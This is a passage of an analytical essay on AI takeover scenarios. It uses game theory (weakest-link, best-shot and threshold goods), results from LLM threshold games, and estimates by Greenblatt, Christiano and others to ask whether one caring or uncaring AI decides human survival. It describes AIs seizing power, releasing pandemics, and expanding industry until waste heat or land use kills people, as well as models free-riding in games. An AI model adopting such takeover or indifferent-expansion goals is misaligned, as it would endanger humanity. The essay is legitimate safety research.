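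In mixed groups, one system can decide the outcome in either direction. Five copies of Gemini with one of Qwen succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Five equal shares total 100 and Qwen's nine payments total 18, which leaves the group 2 short of the target of 120. Groups of models that paid a little extra could still succeed with Qwen as a member. A single Grok was enough for five copies of Qwen to succeed in most games. If each behaved as it did among its own copies, the five would pay 90 and Grok about 35, which exceeds the target by 5. A threshold that a group meets exactly works like a weakest-link good, because any member can make the group fail by paying less. A generous member's extra payment protects the group from one defector.

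However, models that contributed less than others in their group earned more, and most of the other models cut their contributions as more copies of Grok joined. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy whichever models earn more. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and at a risk of 90% the success rate fell to 47%, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. In a population of 30 with random mixing and moderate or high risk, copying instead favoured the model that contributed exactly an equal share. Competition among AIs could therefore eliminate the generous ones or preserve a cooperative type, depending on how they are grouped.

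### What the games can show about powerful AI systems

Huynh and colleagues give good reasons not to treat a high contribution as a sign that a model cares about the group. Four of their five models also paid when the risk was zero, although the payment then cost them money and helped nobody. When the instructions stated that only the model's own cash mattered, three of these four paid much less at zero risk, but two of them still paid a full share at a risk of 10%. Several models correctly identified which choice earned more but kept playing as before. Equal splitting may be a habit from training, in which case we can infer little from it about what a system would do when human survival conflicted with a large gain of its own.

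Behaviour in games carries over to some other tasks. Kumar and colleagues found that models which chose high effort in coordination games also wrote more accurate scientific reports when they worked in teams on a shared budget. This is much weaker evidence about powerful systems with goals of their own than about AI agents given a common goal. The models in these experiments were also not the strongest of their time. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might run in large numbers, and Kumar and colleagues used open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

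More capable systems might calculate their own advantage better and so come closer to the equilibria. But the assumptions behind those equilibria might not hold for them, for example if they can make binding agreements or inspect one another's plans. The arithmetic of a threshold or a minimum would still apply however intelligent the systems were, so they would fail if they provided 118 units when 120 were necessary.

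The games also leave out the participant that matters most here, an AI that does not care whether the good is produced. In the public-goods, minimum-effort and threshold games above, every model's payoff depended on the good, except in the zero-risk games, where nobody's did. The closest to an uncaring AI was a scripted partner in Huynh and colleagues' experiment that contributed nothing in every round. A model with five such partners could not reach the target, since it had 40 units and the target was 120. The five models tested still contributed between 8 and 20 units on average before the outcome was settled, and two of them kept contributing substantial amounts afterwards.

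## Supplying what humans need to live

People could starve even if no AI system attacks them or encroaches on them. Eight billion people depend on fertiliser, fuel, electricity and shipping, and AI systems that hold most of the power in the world may well run all of these. An uncaring AI could close its fertiliser plants because they earn too little. Harvests would fall, but the closure would count as neither attack nor encroachment because it takes no land, water or air from anyone. Humans might also need somebody to supply food, energy or habitat because a war or an earlier burst of industry had ruined their farmland.

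### Why one provider can be enough

Food feeds people equally well whichever AI sends it, and an AI that sends nothing doesn't reduce what the others send. Supply therefore can't be a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome. Once people have enough to live on, more food may improve their lives, but it doesn't change whether they survive. Let $F$ be the resources needed to supply enough. If one AI provides $F$, humans live, and a second AI that also provides $F$ adds very little. Supply is therefore a best-shot good with a minimum contribution of $F$.

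The second provider has some use as a backup. If each provider has a 10% chance of breaking down, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance that both break down is 1%. But two systems that could each do the job face the volunteer's dilemma, and each might wait for the other to act.

Unlike near misses in Hirshleifer's missile defence, partial contributions to supply add up, so two AIs that each provide half a ration together provide a whole one. Strictly speaking, supply is therefore a threshold good, with $F$ as the threshold. It behaves like a best-shot good whenever at least one AI is able and willing to provide $F$ alone. Whether one caring AI is enough thus depends on how large $F$ is compared with what that AI would give up.

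### What it would cost

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. Their industry would kill humans by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. He thinks keeping people alive through this would slow the AIs' expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He expects this delay to be the main loss to the AIs, and puts it at well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. He calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

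The billionth is easy to check. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), the expansion of the universe limits anything that leaves today at the speed of light to a distance of about 16.6 billion light-years. Any delay uses up as much of that distance as light would have covered in the meantime. A month's delay therefore shortens the reachable distance by a twelfth of a light-year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the loss of volume is about three times as large in proportion:

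$$3 \times \frac{1/12}{16.6 \times 10^9} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-11}$$

That is one part in 66 billion. Over a whole year, the loss would be one part in 5.5 billion. The calculation assumes that matter is spread evenly and that the AIs' probes travel at almost the speed of light.

The resources an AI needs depend on what it aims to preserve. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more than keeping people alive in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth of all resources. Uploading, which means scanning people's brains and running them as software, would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. He doesn't count an upload as a death if the person agrees to it, or would agree on reflection. Minimal and broad survival, as defined here, both require living humans, so an AI that treats uploads as sufficient might supply neither.

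The alignment researcher Paul Christiano arrived at similar figures in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people willingly spend far more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well.

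These figures mostly measure what AIs would give up by not wrecking the Earth. If we assume that restraint, supplying what humans need should take far fewer resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping the development of superintelligence, notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. All of humanity therefore needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it. If only 1% of the light shining on crops ended up as food, feeding all of humanity in sealed shelters would take 80 terawatts of light, about a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

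But an AI would have to supply this energy before it had energy in abundance. The whole world now uses about 18 terawatts. An AI that controlled a tenth of that would have to use 44% of its energy to make 800 gigawatts' worth of food, even if it could turn electricity into food without losses. At 1% efficiency, lighting the shelters would take 80 terawatts, which is more than the whole world uses. Once an AI had captured a millionth of the Sun's output, 80 terawatts would be less than a four-millionth of its supply. Early on, broad survival is feasible only if sunlit farms still grow most of the food and the AIs merely keep the machinery going.

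Minimal survival avoids this difficulty. The bodies of 5,000 people use half a megawatt. If 1% of the electricity used to light their crops became food energy, the lighting would take 50 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. Air, water and spare parts would add to this, perhaps many times over, but a system with a modest share of today's economy could probably pay for all of it.

### When caring AIs have to pool their resources

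The most an AI will pay for human survival is its wealth multiplied by the share it would give up. In the following invented example, five AIs together own a million units of wealth.

| AI | Wealth | Largest share it would give | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | nothing | 0 |
| B | 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |
| C | 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |
| D | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| E | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |

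If a sealed habitat for a few thousand people costs 15 units, either B or E can build it alone. E owns only a thousandth of the wealth, but it cares enough to be the second most useful system in the group. If the habitat costs 25 units, only B can build it alone, though C, D and E could build it together if B did nothing.

Now suppose that keeping everyone alive costs 55 units. No AI can pay that alone, but together the four caring AIs would pay up to 68. Both B and E must contribute, since the group could raise only 38 without B and 48 without E. The AIs now face the same coordination problem as the players in the threshold games. If B and E can't agree, each might build its own habitat for 15 units. Either habitat would be enough for humans to survive in the minimal sense, but most people would die even though the four AIs could have paid to save everyone. If keeping everyone alive cost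 100 units, the four couldn't raise enough even by cooperating fully.

The same reasoning applies to Greenblatt's estimate, which is a share of all the AIs' resources together. Let $f$ be the cost of survival as a fraction of the total and $w$ the fraction that one AI owns. That AI can pay alone only if it would give up at least a share $s$ of its own wealth, where

$$s \ge \frac{f}{w}$$

If $f$ is a billionth, an AI that owns everything only has to care enough to give up a billionth of its wealth. One that owns 1% has to give up a ten-millionth of its wealth, and one that owns a millionth has to give up a thousandth. Dividing power among more systems therefore raises the level of concern any one of them needs to act alone. If all of them care equally and pool their money, the level needed doesn't change, because a billionth of each system's wealth adds up to a billionth of the total.

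### Competition between the AIs

Greenblatt names competition as one of three cases in which a small motive would not be enough. If several AIs are in an industrial race and can't coordinate, keeping humans alive might take up a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried it. Christiano explains in his comment that a society of AIs gains almost nothing in the long run by growing a few days faster, but a single AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share of the total. He thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

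A simple growth model, which is not theirs, shows how much more an AI can lose by pausing when it has a rival. Two equal AIs each double in size every month. One pauses for a month to look after humans, which leaves it half the size of its rival and cuts its share of the total from 50% to 33%. If they double every week, its share falls to about 5%. Without a rival, it would have lost only one part in 66 billion from the same pause. If both had paused for a month, their shares would have stayed equal, and each would have lost only its part of that one in 66 billion.

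Supplying humans does not by itself require an AI to pause its growth. An AI that spends 1% of its capital on food for humans falls 1% behind, whatever the doubling time. The race with other AIs matters most when the caring AI is small or has to feed everyone early, because the bill might then take half of what it owns. As the AI grows, a fixed bill takes up less of its budget, so a caring AI that survives the early race could start supplying humans later with a small share of its budget. Until then, humans would have to live on what they had stored or could grow themselves.

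The other two cases in Greenblatt's list concern the AI itself. It may be impatient, so that a month's delay loses it much more than a millionth of what it values. Or it may never get around to helping. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do well at pursuing tiny priorities that require few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, know this, and still not do it. Several caring AIs would probably reduce this risk, since one might act where another forgot, unless they all overlooked the same things.

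### How likely a small motive is

In the original post, Greenblatt guessed that after a takeover there was an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also guessed that there was a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning that the AIs would be willing to use more than a thousandth of their resources to keep humans alive, and this would overcome most of the obstacles.

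He later gave somewhat less optimistic numbers in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The table shows both sets, which are personal guesses about what would happen given a takeover.

| | Original post | Later comment |
|---|---|---|
| AIs have some motive to keep humans alive | 85%, from any source | 35% from their own values; 75% from trade, on two conditions |
| Industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity | 25% | 35% (more than half of people) |
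| Human extinction, or something close to it, from the same cause | 15% | 25% |

The trade would be with other powerful beings that want humans to live, such as aliens the AIs might meet. It includes "acausal" trade, in which the two sides never make contact and each acts on its reasoning about what the other would do. The 75% applies only if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody else offers more for a different outcome.

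If the two sources of motivation were independent and both conditions always held, the chance of having at least one would be 84%, close to the original 85%. But Greenblatt agrees that the two are correlated, and the conditions may fail, so the revised figures imply a lower chance. More importantly, an AI that keeps humans alive only because someone pays it is not a caring AI in the sense used here, so only the 35% is relevant to caring AIs. That figure is a guess about whichever AIs end up in power, taken together, and is only weak evidence of the chance that at least one member of a mixed group cares.

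Some readers thought even this too high. One commenter on Redwood Research's site put the chance that the AIs would care "even a little bit", for any reason, at no more than 10–15%, with only 1% for preferences left over from training. In the same reader's example of such a preference, an AI loses 1 point for each human it kills, gains 10 points by giving a star to humans, and gains 1,000 by using the star itself. Killing eight billion people would cost it 8 billion points, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid that, but it would not give humans even one star otherwise. An AI like this would slow down its own industry to avoid killing people, but if they were starving for some other reason, it might do nothing, because it would not have killed them.

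### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt infers that an AI that cares slightly will give up a slight share of its resources. A commenter on the post called this step a fallacy. Suppose that saving the Earth requires giving up one galaxy out of a billion. That share is tiny, but it contains a hundred billion stars, and the AI has other uses for them. Similarly, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. In the commenter's view, small motives would matter only if the AI had some extra feature, such as a taste for variety or strongly diminishing returns on everything else it wants.

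A little algebra, which is not from the exchange, shows what the disagreement depends on. An AI has resources $R$ and can keep humans alive by paying $F$. Suppose first that resources are worth the same to it however many it has. It will then pay only if it values human survival more than whatever else $F$ would buy, and being rich makes no difference. Suppose instead that every doubling of its resources is worth the same, so that their value to it is $\ln R$. If human survival is worth $\varepsilon$, it pays when

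$$\varepsilon > \ln R - \ln(R - F) \approx \frac{F}{R}$$

This AI decides by the share of its resources it would have to give up, so a concern for humans slightly larger than a billionth is enough for it to give up a billionth of them. The commenter means the first AI.

Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. By slight caring he meant a willingness to devote between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources to humans, even after learning how large those resources are. The shopper has only a slight preference. He conceded that an AI which cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive, but said that people often have other kinds of motives. He thought even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepted this as a description of human behaviour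 but thought it a bad fit for agents built by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results.

The reply answers the charge of fallacy, since an AI that is by definition willing to spend a certain share of its resources will spend that share. But the conclusion then depends on how common such motives are, and neither side offered evidence about the kind of AI that would hold this much power. For supply, one sufficiently wealthy AI with a motive of Greenblatt's kind would be enough, even if no other AI shared it.

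The objection is also much weaker against supplying humans than against the delay Greenblatt considered. With the commenter's numbers, there are $10^{20}$ stars within reach, so a month's delay loses about 1.5 billion of them. If an AI that has already captured a millionth of the Sun's output and doubles in size every month diverts 80 terawatts to light crops for eight billion people, it delays its growth by less than a second and loses roughly 460 stars. An AI that weighs everything in absolute terms would still have to value humanity more than 460 stars, but that loss is about three million times smaller than the loss from a month's delay.

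Under any of these assumptions, an AI that can easily spare resources for humans won't necessarily do so. Yudkowsky's article illustrates this by comparing the sunlight that falls on the Earth, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford to; he has to want to. Even if he gave $77 to random goals until he ran out of money, he would fund fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible goals than that. So if humans need only a small share of the available resources, a caring AI can more easily support them on its own, but an uncaring AI still has no reason to.

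### Whether the help would be what humans need

Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, says in his replies under *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he argues that the AI's other preferences would distort this one, so it would not result in the survival of the people now alive.

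*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, develops the argument. People who want to preserve nature would probably also change it to satisfy their other wishes, for instance by removing the mosquitoes that kill children or anaesthetising animals that larvae eat alive. In the same way, an AI with millions of preferences might devote a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" and still want to change the people. The AI could also interpret that phrase in many ways. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time someone wishes for it. It might scan everyone's brain and discard the bodies to save matter, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

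Christiano disputed this in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. By kindness he meant respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. Someone kind in this sense who learns that the creatures he is helping hate the help will try something else. He doesn't need a perfect theory of their good to see that they would rather not die. Soares replied that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to "learning the meaning of friendship". Oliver Habryka, another participant, expected an AI that reflected on its kindness to stop favouring existing minds over better ones it could create. Christiano didn't believe that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they thought about it for long enough, and the exchange did not settle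 the matter.

The distortion argument is stronger against a good future than against survival, because a caring AI can get a great deal wrong about humans and still supply what their bodies need. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what it would take for people to flourish, and in several of their examples people survive without flourishing. In one, the AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In another, it builds a small habitable world and fulfils people's spiteful wishes along with their kind ones. These would be sad or terrible places to live, but they have food and air.

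Distortion does, however, reduce the number of AIs that count as providers. An AI that spends its billionth on simulations or improved humans contributes nothing to the survival of existing people. In the example of the five AIs, suppose that B cares about digital copies instead. E can still build the habitat with 15 units, but the others can now contribute at most 38, which is too little for broad survival because that requires 55. If one AI can provide enough alone, a second caring AI is useful mainly because it might understand "keeping humans alive" in the ordinary way when the first does not. Caring AIs that have to pool their resources also have to agree on what to use them for.

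## Refraining from harming humans

One AI can feed humans regardless of what the others do, but it can't refrain from harm on the others' behalf. This is the basis for the claim that a single uncaring AI is enough to doom humans, no matter how many others care.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt writes that AIs might not want to expand their industry fast, either because they don't care about growth or because they dislike change. But if several AIs have some power and even a subset of them wants fast expansion, it will happen unless the AIs coordinate or others actively fight those that want it. He doesn't expect a dislike of expansion to change the outcome much, since AIs might kill humans as a side effect of whatever else they were doing.

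This seems right about expansion, because an AI can start building without anyone's permission and its neighbours' restraint doesn't slow it down. But expansion doesn't always kill everyone. A factory the size of a city would displace or kill the people who lived there, but might hardly affect people on other continents. Whether one expanding AI can end humanity depends on how much harm it does and how far the harm spreads.

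### What the claim needs

An uncaring AI dooms humans only if four conditions hold: it gains something by encroaching on humans or attacking them, it can do lethal damage on its own, no other AI stops it, and no other AI offers it enough to hold back or threatens it with something worse. Greenblatt's two exceptions, coordination and fighting, are cases where one of the last two conditions fails. If all four hold, abstention is a weakest-link good, and the restraint of every other AI cannot save humans. If any one fails, humans can survive that AI.

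An uncaring AI can harm humans for a very small gain, because it gives no weight to the harm. If boiling a lake saved it a day's work on a cooling system, it would boil the lake. But the gain has to exceed the resources and effort the AI uses to get it. An AI whose only goal is to run a fixed number of data centres has no use for more land, and one that has moved most of its industry into space may gain too little from the Earth to justify the effort.

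It is less obvious that an AI would gain anything from a deliberate attack. In the comments on Greenblatt's post, one reader argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, so releasing a killer virus would make the rest of its plan much safer. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could build up control gradually. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve its chances much compared with killing 30%, and noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Other readers objected that an AI, unlike a coup leader, doesn't need a population to rule.

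Both sides had in mind an AI that was still taking power from humans. If AIs already hold nearly all the power, humans threaten them less, so AIs have less reason to attack humans. That reason could become stronger again if humans were useful to a rival AI, for example as workers or soldiers, because killing them would weaken the rival.

Whether an AI can do lethal damage alone depends on its means as well as its values. The weakest-link formula treats an uncaring AI that runs one warehouse the same as an uncaring AI that runs a continent, because both show zero restraint. But the first is no danger to humanity unless the warehouse contains something like a virus laboratory, so measuring damage is better than measuring restraint. Let $d_i$ be the damage that the $i$-th AI does. These damages combine differently for three kinds of harm. This division is added here for the AI case and does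 not come from the literature on public goods.

| Kind of harm | What happens to humans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One AI can complete it alone | They die if the largest $d_i$ reaches a lethal level | An engineered pandemic |
| It accumulates up to a tolerance level | They die if the sum of all $d_i$ passes the level | Waste heat |
| It stays local | Each $d_i$ removes some land or some lives | Clearing farmland |

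### Harm that one AI can complete alone

A pandemic spreads by itself once somebody has released it. If one AI in ten releases a virus, the restraint of the other nine does not make that virus less harmful, so abstention here is a pure weakest-link good. The AI that releases it would have to be very capable in biology and have access to a laboratory, but it could own a thousandth of what the other AIs own.

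Greenblatt mentions a pandemic as one way rogue AIs might cause mass deaths while trying to seize power. Assuming that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction first, he guesses that takeover attempts would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Killing a large part of humanity is much easier than killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in sealed habitats. An attack well within one AI's power might therefore end broad survival but leave minimal survival intact.

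He gives AIs that want to kill humans a 4% chance of causing extinction, compared with the 15% he originally gave industrial expansion. Such AIs are hostile rather than uncaring, so they fall outside the question of what one uncaring AI would do. On these guesses, most of the extinction risk comes from expansion, which is slower and more visible than a pandemic and usually takes far more resources.

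### Harm that adds up: the example of waste heat

All machines give off heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that the heat from computing is strictly proportional to its scale and speed. The ratio isn't fixed over time, because better chips do more work per watt, but an AI that used every improvement to compute more would still produce more heat. That heat warms the whole planet no matter who releases it.

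The following illustration shows how much heat humans could tolerate. Suppose that 10 °C of warming would end broad survival, mainly by ruining harvests. The true limit could be lower or higher. Suppose also that each extra watt per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, eventually warms the planet by about 0.8 °C. The Earth's surface is $5.1 \times 10^{14}$ square metres, so the power needed is

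$$\frac{10}{0.8} \times 5.1 \times 10^{14} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ watts}$$

or 6,400 terawatts.

The 0.8 is the uncertain part. It roughly follows from assuming that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by 3 °C, a common estimate that includes feedbacks such as extra water vapour. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a much simpler model that keeps the planet's reflectivity and the heat-trapping effect of its atmosphere fixed. Its formula implies only about 0.3 °C per watt per square metre, which would put the limit at 18,000 terawatts. In the paper's comparison for the continental United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while a climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula may therefore be somewhat low, but this comparison doesn't confirm the 0.8.

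Both limits are far above the world's current energy use. Balbi and Lingam put global energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts. That is slightly more than the 18 assumed above for feeding humans. Spread over the Earth, it comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases humans have added. Waste heat would have to grow about 310-fold to reach the lower limit and about 870-fold to reach the higher one.

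With exponential growth, the difference between the two limits matters little. An AI that started with 2 terawatts, a tenth of today's total, would pass the lower limit after about 12 doublings and the higher one after about 13. If its power use doubled every month, as in the growth model used above for competing AIs, it would pass both in about a year. Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year.

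Suppose ten AIs each produce 640 terawatts, which puts their total at the lower limit of 6,400 terawatts. One of them then keeps growing. The table shows how much the other nine would have to cut back to keep the total at that limit.

| Growth of one AI | Its heat (terawatts) | Left for the other nine | Cut the nine must make |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 5,760 | 0% |
| Doubles | 1,280 | 5,120 | 11% |
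| Grows fivefold | 3,200 | 3,200 | 44% |
| Grows tenfold | 6,400 | 0 | 100% |

When the expander has only doubled, this is a summation problem with a threshold. Humans are safe despite the expander's lack of restraint if each of the others gives up a ninth of its power. As the expander grows, the others have to give up more. After only 3.3 doublings, a tenfold increase, it uses up the whole limit, and if it grows any further, nothing the others do with their own machines can help. Abstention has then become a weakest-link good, although the physics of heat hasn't changed.

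Let $T$ be the tolerance level. An AI can doom humans by itself if its damage is more than $T$, but not if its damage is less than $T$, because the others could then in principle reduce theirs to zero. Whether they would do so depends on whether they care about humans. Uncaring AIs won't cut their power for the sake of humans, so if eight of the other nine were uncaring, the one caring AI could free up at most its own 640 terawatts. That would be just enough to offset one other AI doubling its power.

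The planet would also take time to warm. Heating the top 100 metres of the ocean by 10 °C takes about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ joules, which 6,400 terawatts would deliver in seven years if none of the heat escaped. This delay would give the other AIs some time to react to an AI that had stopped growing. If its power use kept doubling every month, the same heat would build up only about six months after it passed the limit. The land would warm faster than the sea.

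People who write about AI takeover sometimes imagine much more heat than this. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, discusses an AI that boils the oceans by using them as a coolant. Boiling them away would take 6,400 terawatts for about 18,000 years. An AI could pass the heat limit for human farming long before it boiled the oceans, and without noticing that the limit existed.

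### A real breach: CFC-11

Countries have had to enforce a limit of this kind for the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy it, including CFC-11, a chemical used in making insulating foam. World production of CFC-11 was supposed to end by 2010.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found evidence that someone was still making CFC-11. They measured the air at remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then fell only about half as fast. The gap between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened by half, which suggested a new source in the north. In Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial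 gases that come largely from eastern Asia. The simplest explanation was that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes from an earlier average of 54,000. Changes in upper-atmosphere winds may have accounted for up to half of that apparent rise.

A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40–60% of the global rise.

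The breach slowed the recovery but did not undo it. The amount of CFC-11 in the air kept falling even in the worst years, because the atmosphere destroyed it faster than factories and old foam released it. Montzka and colleagues assume that CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the air, and a rough calculation from their figures suggests that emissions would have had to rise about three times as much as they did to stop the decline. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), by the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, reports that emissions fell to about 45,000 tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020. It estimates that the unreported production will delay the recovery of ozone over the poles by up to three years, and the global recovery by about one year.

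Cumulative harm works this way when the offender is small compared with the limit. The other countries' restraint still mattered after one region broke the agreement, because they had cut their own emissions enough to leave room under the limit for that region's excess.

Legal emissions may do more damage than the illegal ones did. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that about 3.6% escapes and that this use of the chemicals grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, they expect the emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. So an agreement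 among AIs that outlawed one large encroacher could still fail because it permitted many small encroachments.

The AI case differs from the CFC-11 case in several ways, most of which make it worse. Many businesses were responsible in China, rather than a single actor. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 across the country's foam industry. Each firm's emissions were tiny compared with the limit, whereas a powerful AI could exceed the limit by itself. The firms' emissions also levelled off, while an AI that doubled its heat output every year would multiply it 32-fold in five years, about as long as the CFC-11 breach lasted before scientists reported it.

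The firms also had a government above them, and the people who ran them needed the ozone layer as much as anyone else. Emissions fell soon after the discovery. An uncaring AI might have no authority above it and no need for the ozone layer. AIs would have an easier task in one respect, because an AI could hardly hide that it was using ten times as much power as the whole world does now, whereas CFC-11 was hard to trace because the quantities were so small. Natural variation makes ozone harder still to monitor. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone hole was the largest in a decade, but scientists at the US agencies NOAA and NASA attribute this to an unusually powerful polar vortex and say that the long-term recovery remains on track.

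### Harm that stays local

An AI can do less damage through heat by using solar power. Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power warms the planet less than the same amount of power from nuclear or fossil fuel, since the panels mostly absorb light that would have warmed the ground anyway. But the panels need land. At 20% efficiency, generating 640 terawatts would take about 7% of the world's land, roughly the area of Europe, even if air and clouds blocked no light. Generating all 6,400 terawatts would take about 70%. The AI would still be encroaching on humans, though people who live away from the panels may not feel it.

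Such harm has no natural tolerance level. If an AI takes 7% of the world's farmland, humans lose about 7% of their harvest. They might make up for it by feeding fewer crops to animals, or 560 million people might go hungry. Each further piece of land an AI takes makes things somewhat worse, so restraint by one AI helps whatever the others do, which is not true of restraint from releasing a virus.

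A partial loss can still become total if the AI taking land never stops. An AI that holds 1% of the land and doubles its holdings every year has 64% after six years and would need more than all of it to double again. A commitment to growth is therefore more dangerous than a large but fixed demand. An AI that takes a fifth of the Earth and then stops leaves room for most people, but one that takes a hundredth and keeps growing eventually won't, unless something such as another AI's border stops it.

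Borders can contain local harm, but they can't contain heat or a virus. Suppose ten AIs each control a tenth of the land and respect one another's borders. Nine are uncaring and clear their territory completely. The other is a caring AI that leaves its land to humans. If that land is as fertile as the rest and yields don't change, it can feed about 800 million people. Broad survival fails because nine in ten people lose their food, but minimal survival is almost certain.

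For minimal survival, refraining from taking land can be a best-shot good, meaning that the outcome depends on the largest habitable piece that any one AI leaves alone. This is the reverse of the usual case, in which one willing AI is enough to supply a good but every AI must abstain from a harm. It works only if the nine uncaring AIs stay on their side of the border, and they have no reason to do so for the humans' sake. They might do so because they would lose more in a fight with the tenth AI than its land is worth.

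### How size and the kind of survival decide the type

The next table combines the three kinds of harm with the two kinds of survival. Its entries follow from the examples above, assuming that no AI defends humans or pays anyone not to harm them.

| Harm | Broad survival | Minimal survival |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that one AI can release | Weakest-link | Weakest-link only if the virus reaches every refuge |
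| Waste heat, no AI near the limit alone | Summation with a threshold | The same, with a higher threshold |
| Waste heat, one AI above the limit | Weakest-link | Best-shot, while one AI can keep a habitat cool |
| Taking land | Graded loss from the total taken | Best-shot, if the AIs respect borders |

Broad survival counts as lost once most people have died, so even a gradual loss of land has a point at which that threshold is crossed. Nothing physical happens at that point, and losing the last hectare before it is no worse for the people who depended on that land than losing the first hectare after it.

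The claim that one uncaring AI is enough is strongest for broad survival. Even an AI with few resources could be decisive by releasing a virus, if it had a reason to. To be decisive through heat, an AI would have to produce more than the whole planet can tolerate. Until then, humans could live with one or two uncaring AIs if the rest kept their own heat low enough. The claim is therefore more doubtful early on, when AIs are small compared with the Earth, and becomes more convincing each time they double in size.

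Minimal survival depends less on every AI refraining from harm. Even if other AIs' actions warmed the Earth by 10 °C, an AI could cool a sealed habitat with ordinary machinery, and one caring AI may be able to supply everything the people inside need. But if an expander tries to use all the matter on Earth, it will reach the habitat too, and cooling and food will not be enough to keep those people alive.

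## Defending humans against AIs that do not refrain

A caring AI that has built a habitat for humans may have to stop another AI from dismantling it. If it succeeds, the other AI's lack of restraint does no harm. The same would be true of a protector that could guard the whole Earth. Suppose nine of ten AIs would each take land that humans need, but the tenth is strong enough to stop them all. Humans then survive even though the nine are indifferent to them. Protection thus turns a weakest-link problem, where the outcome depends on the least restrained AI, into a best-shot problem, where it depends on the most effective protector.

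Caring AIs may also be able to combine their forces, which would make protection closer to a threshold good. But unlike the cost of food, this threshold is not fixed, because it rises with the encroacher's effort.

### Guarding and hunting

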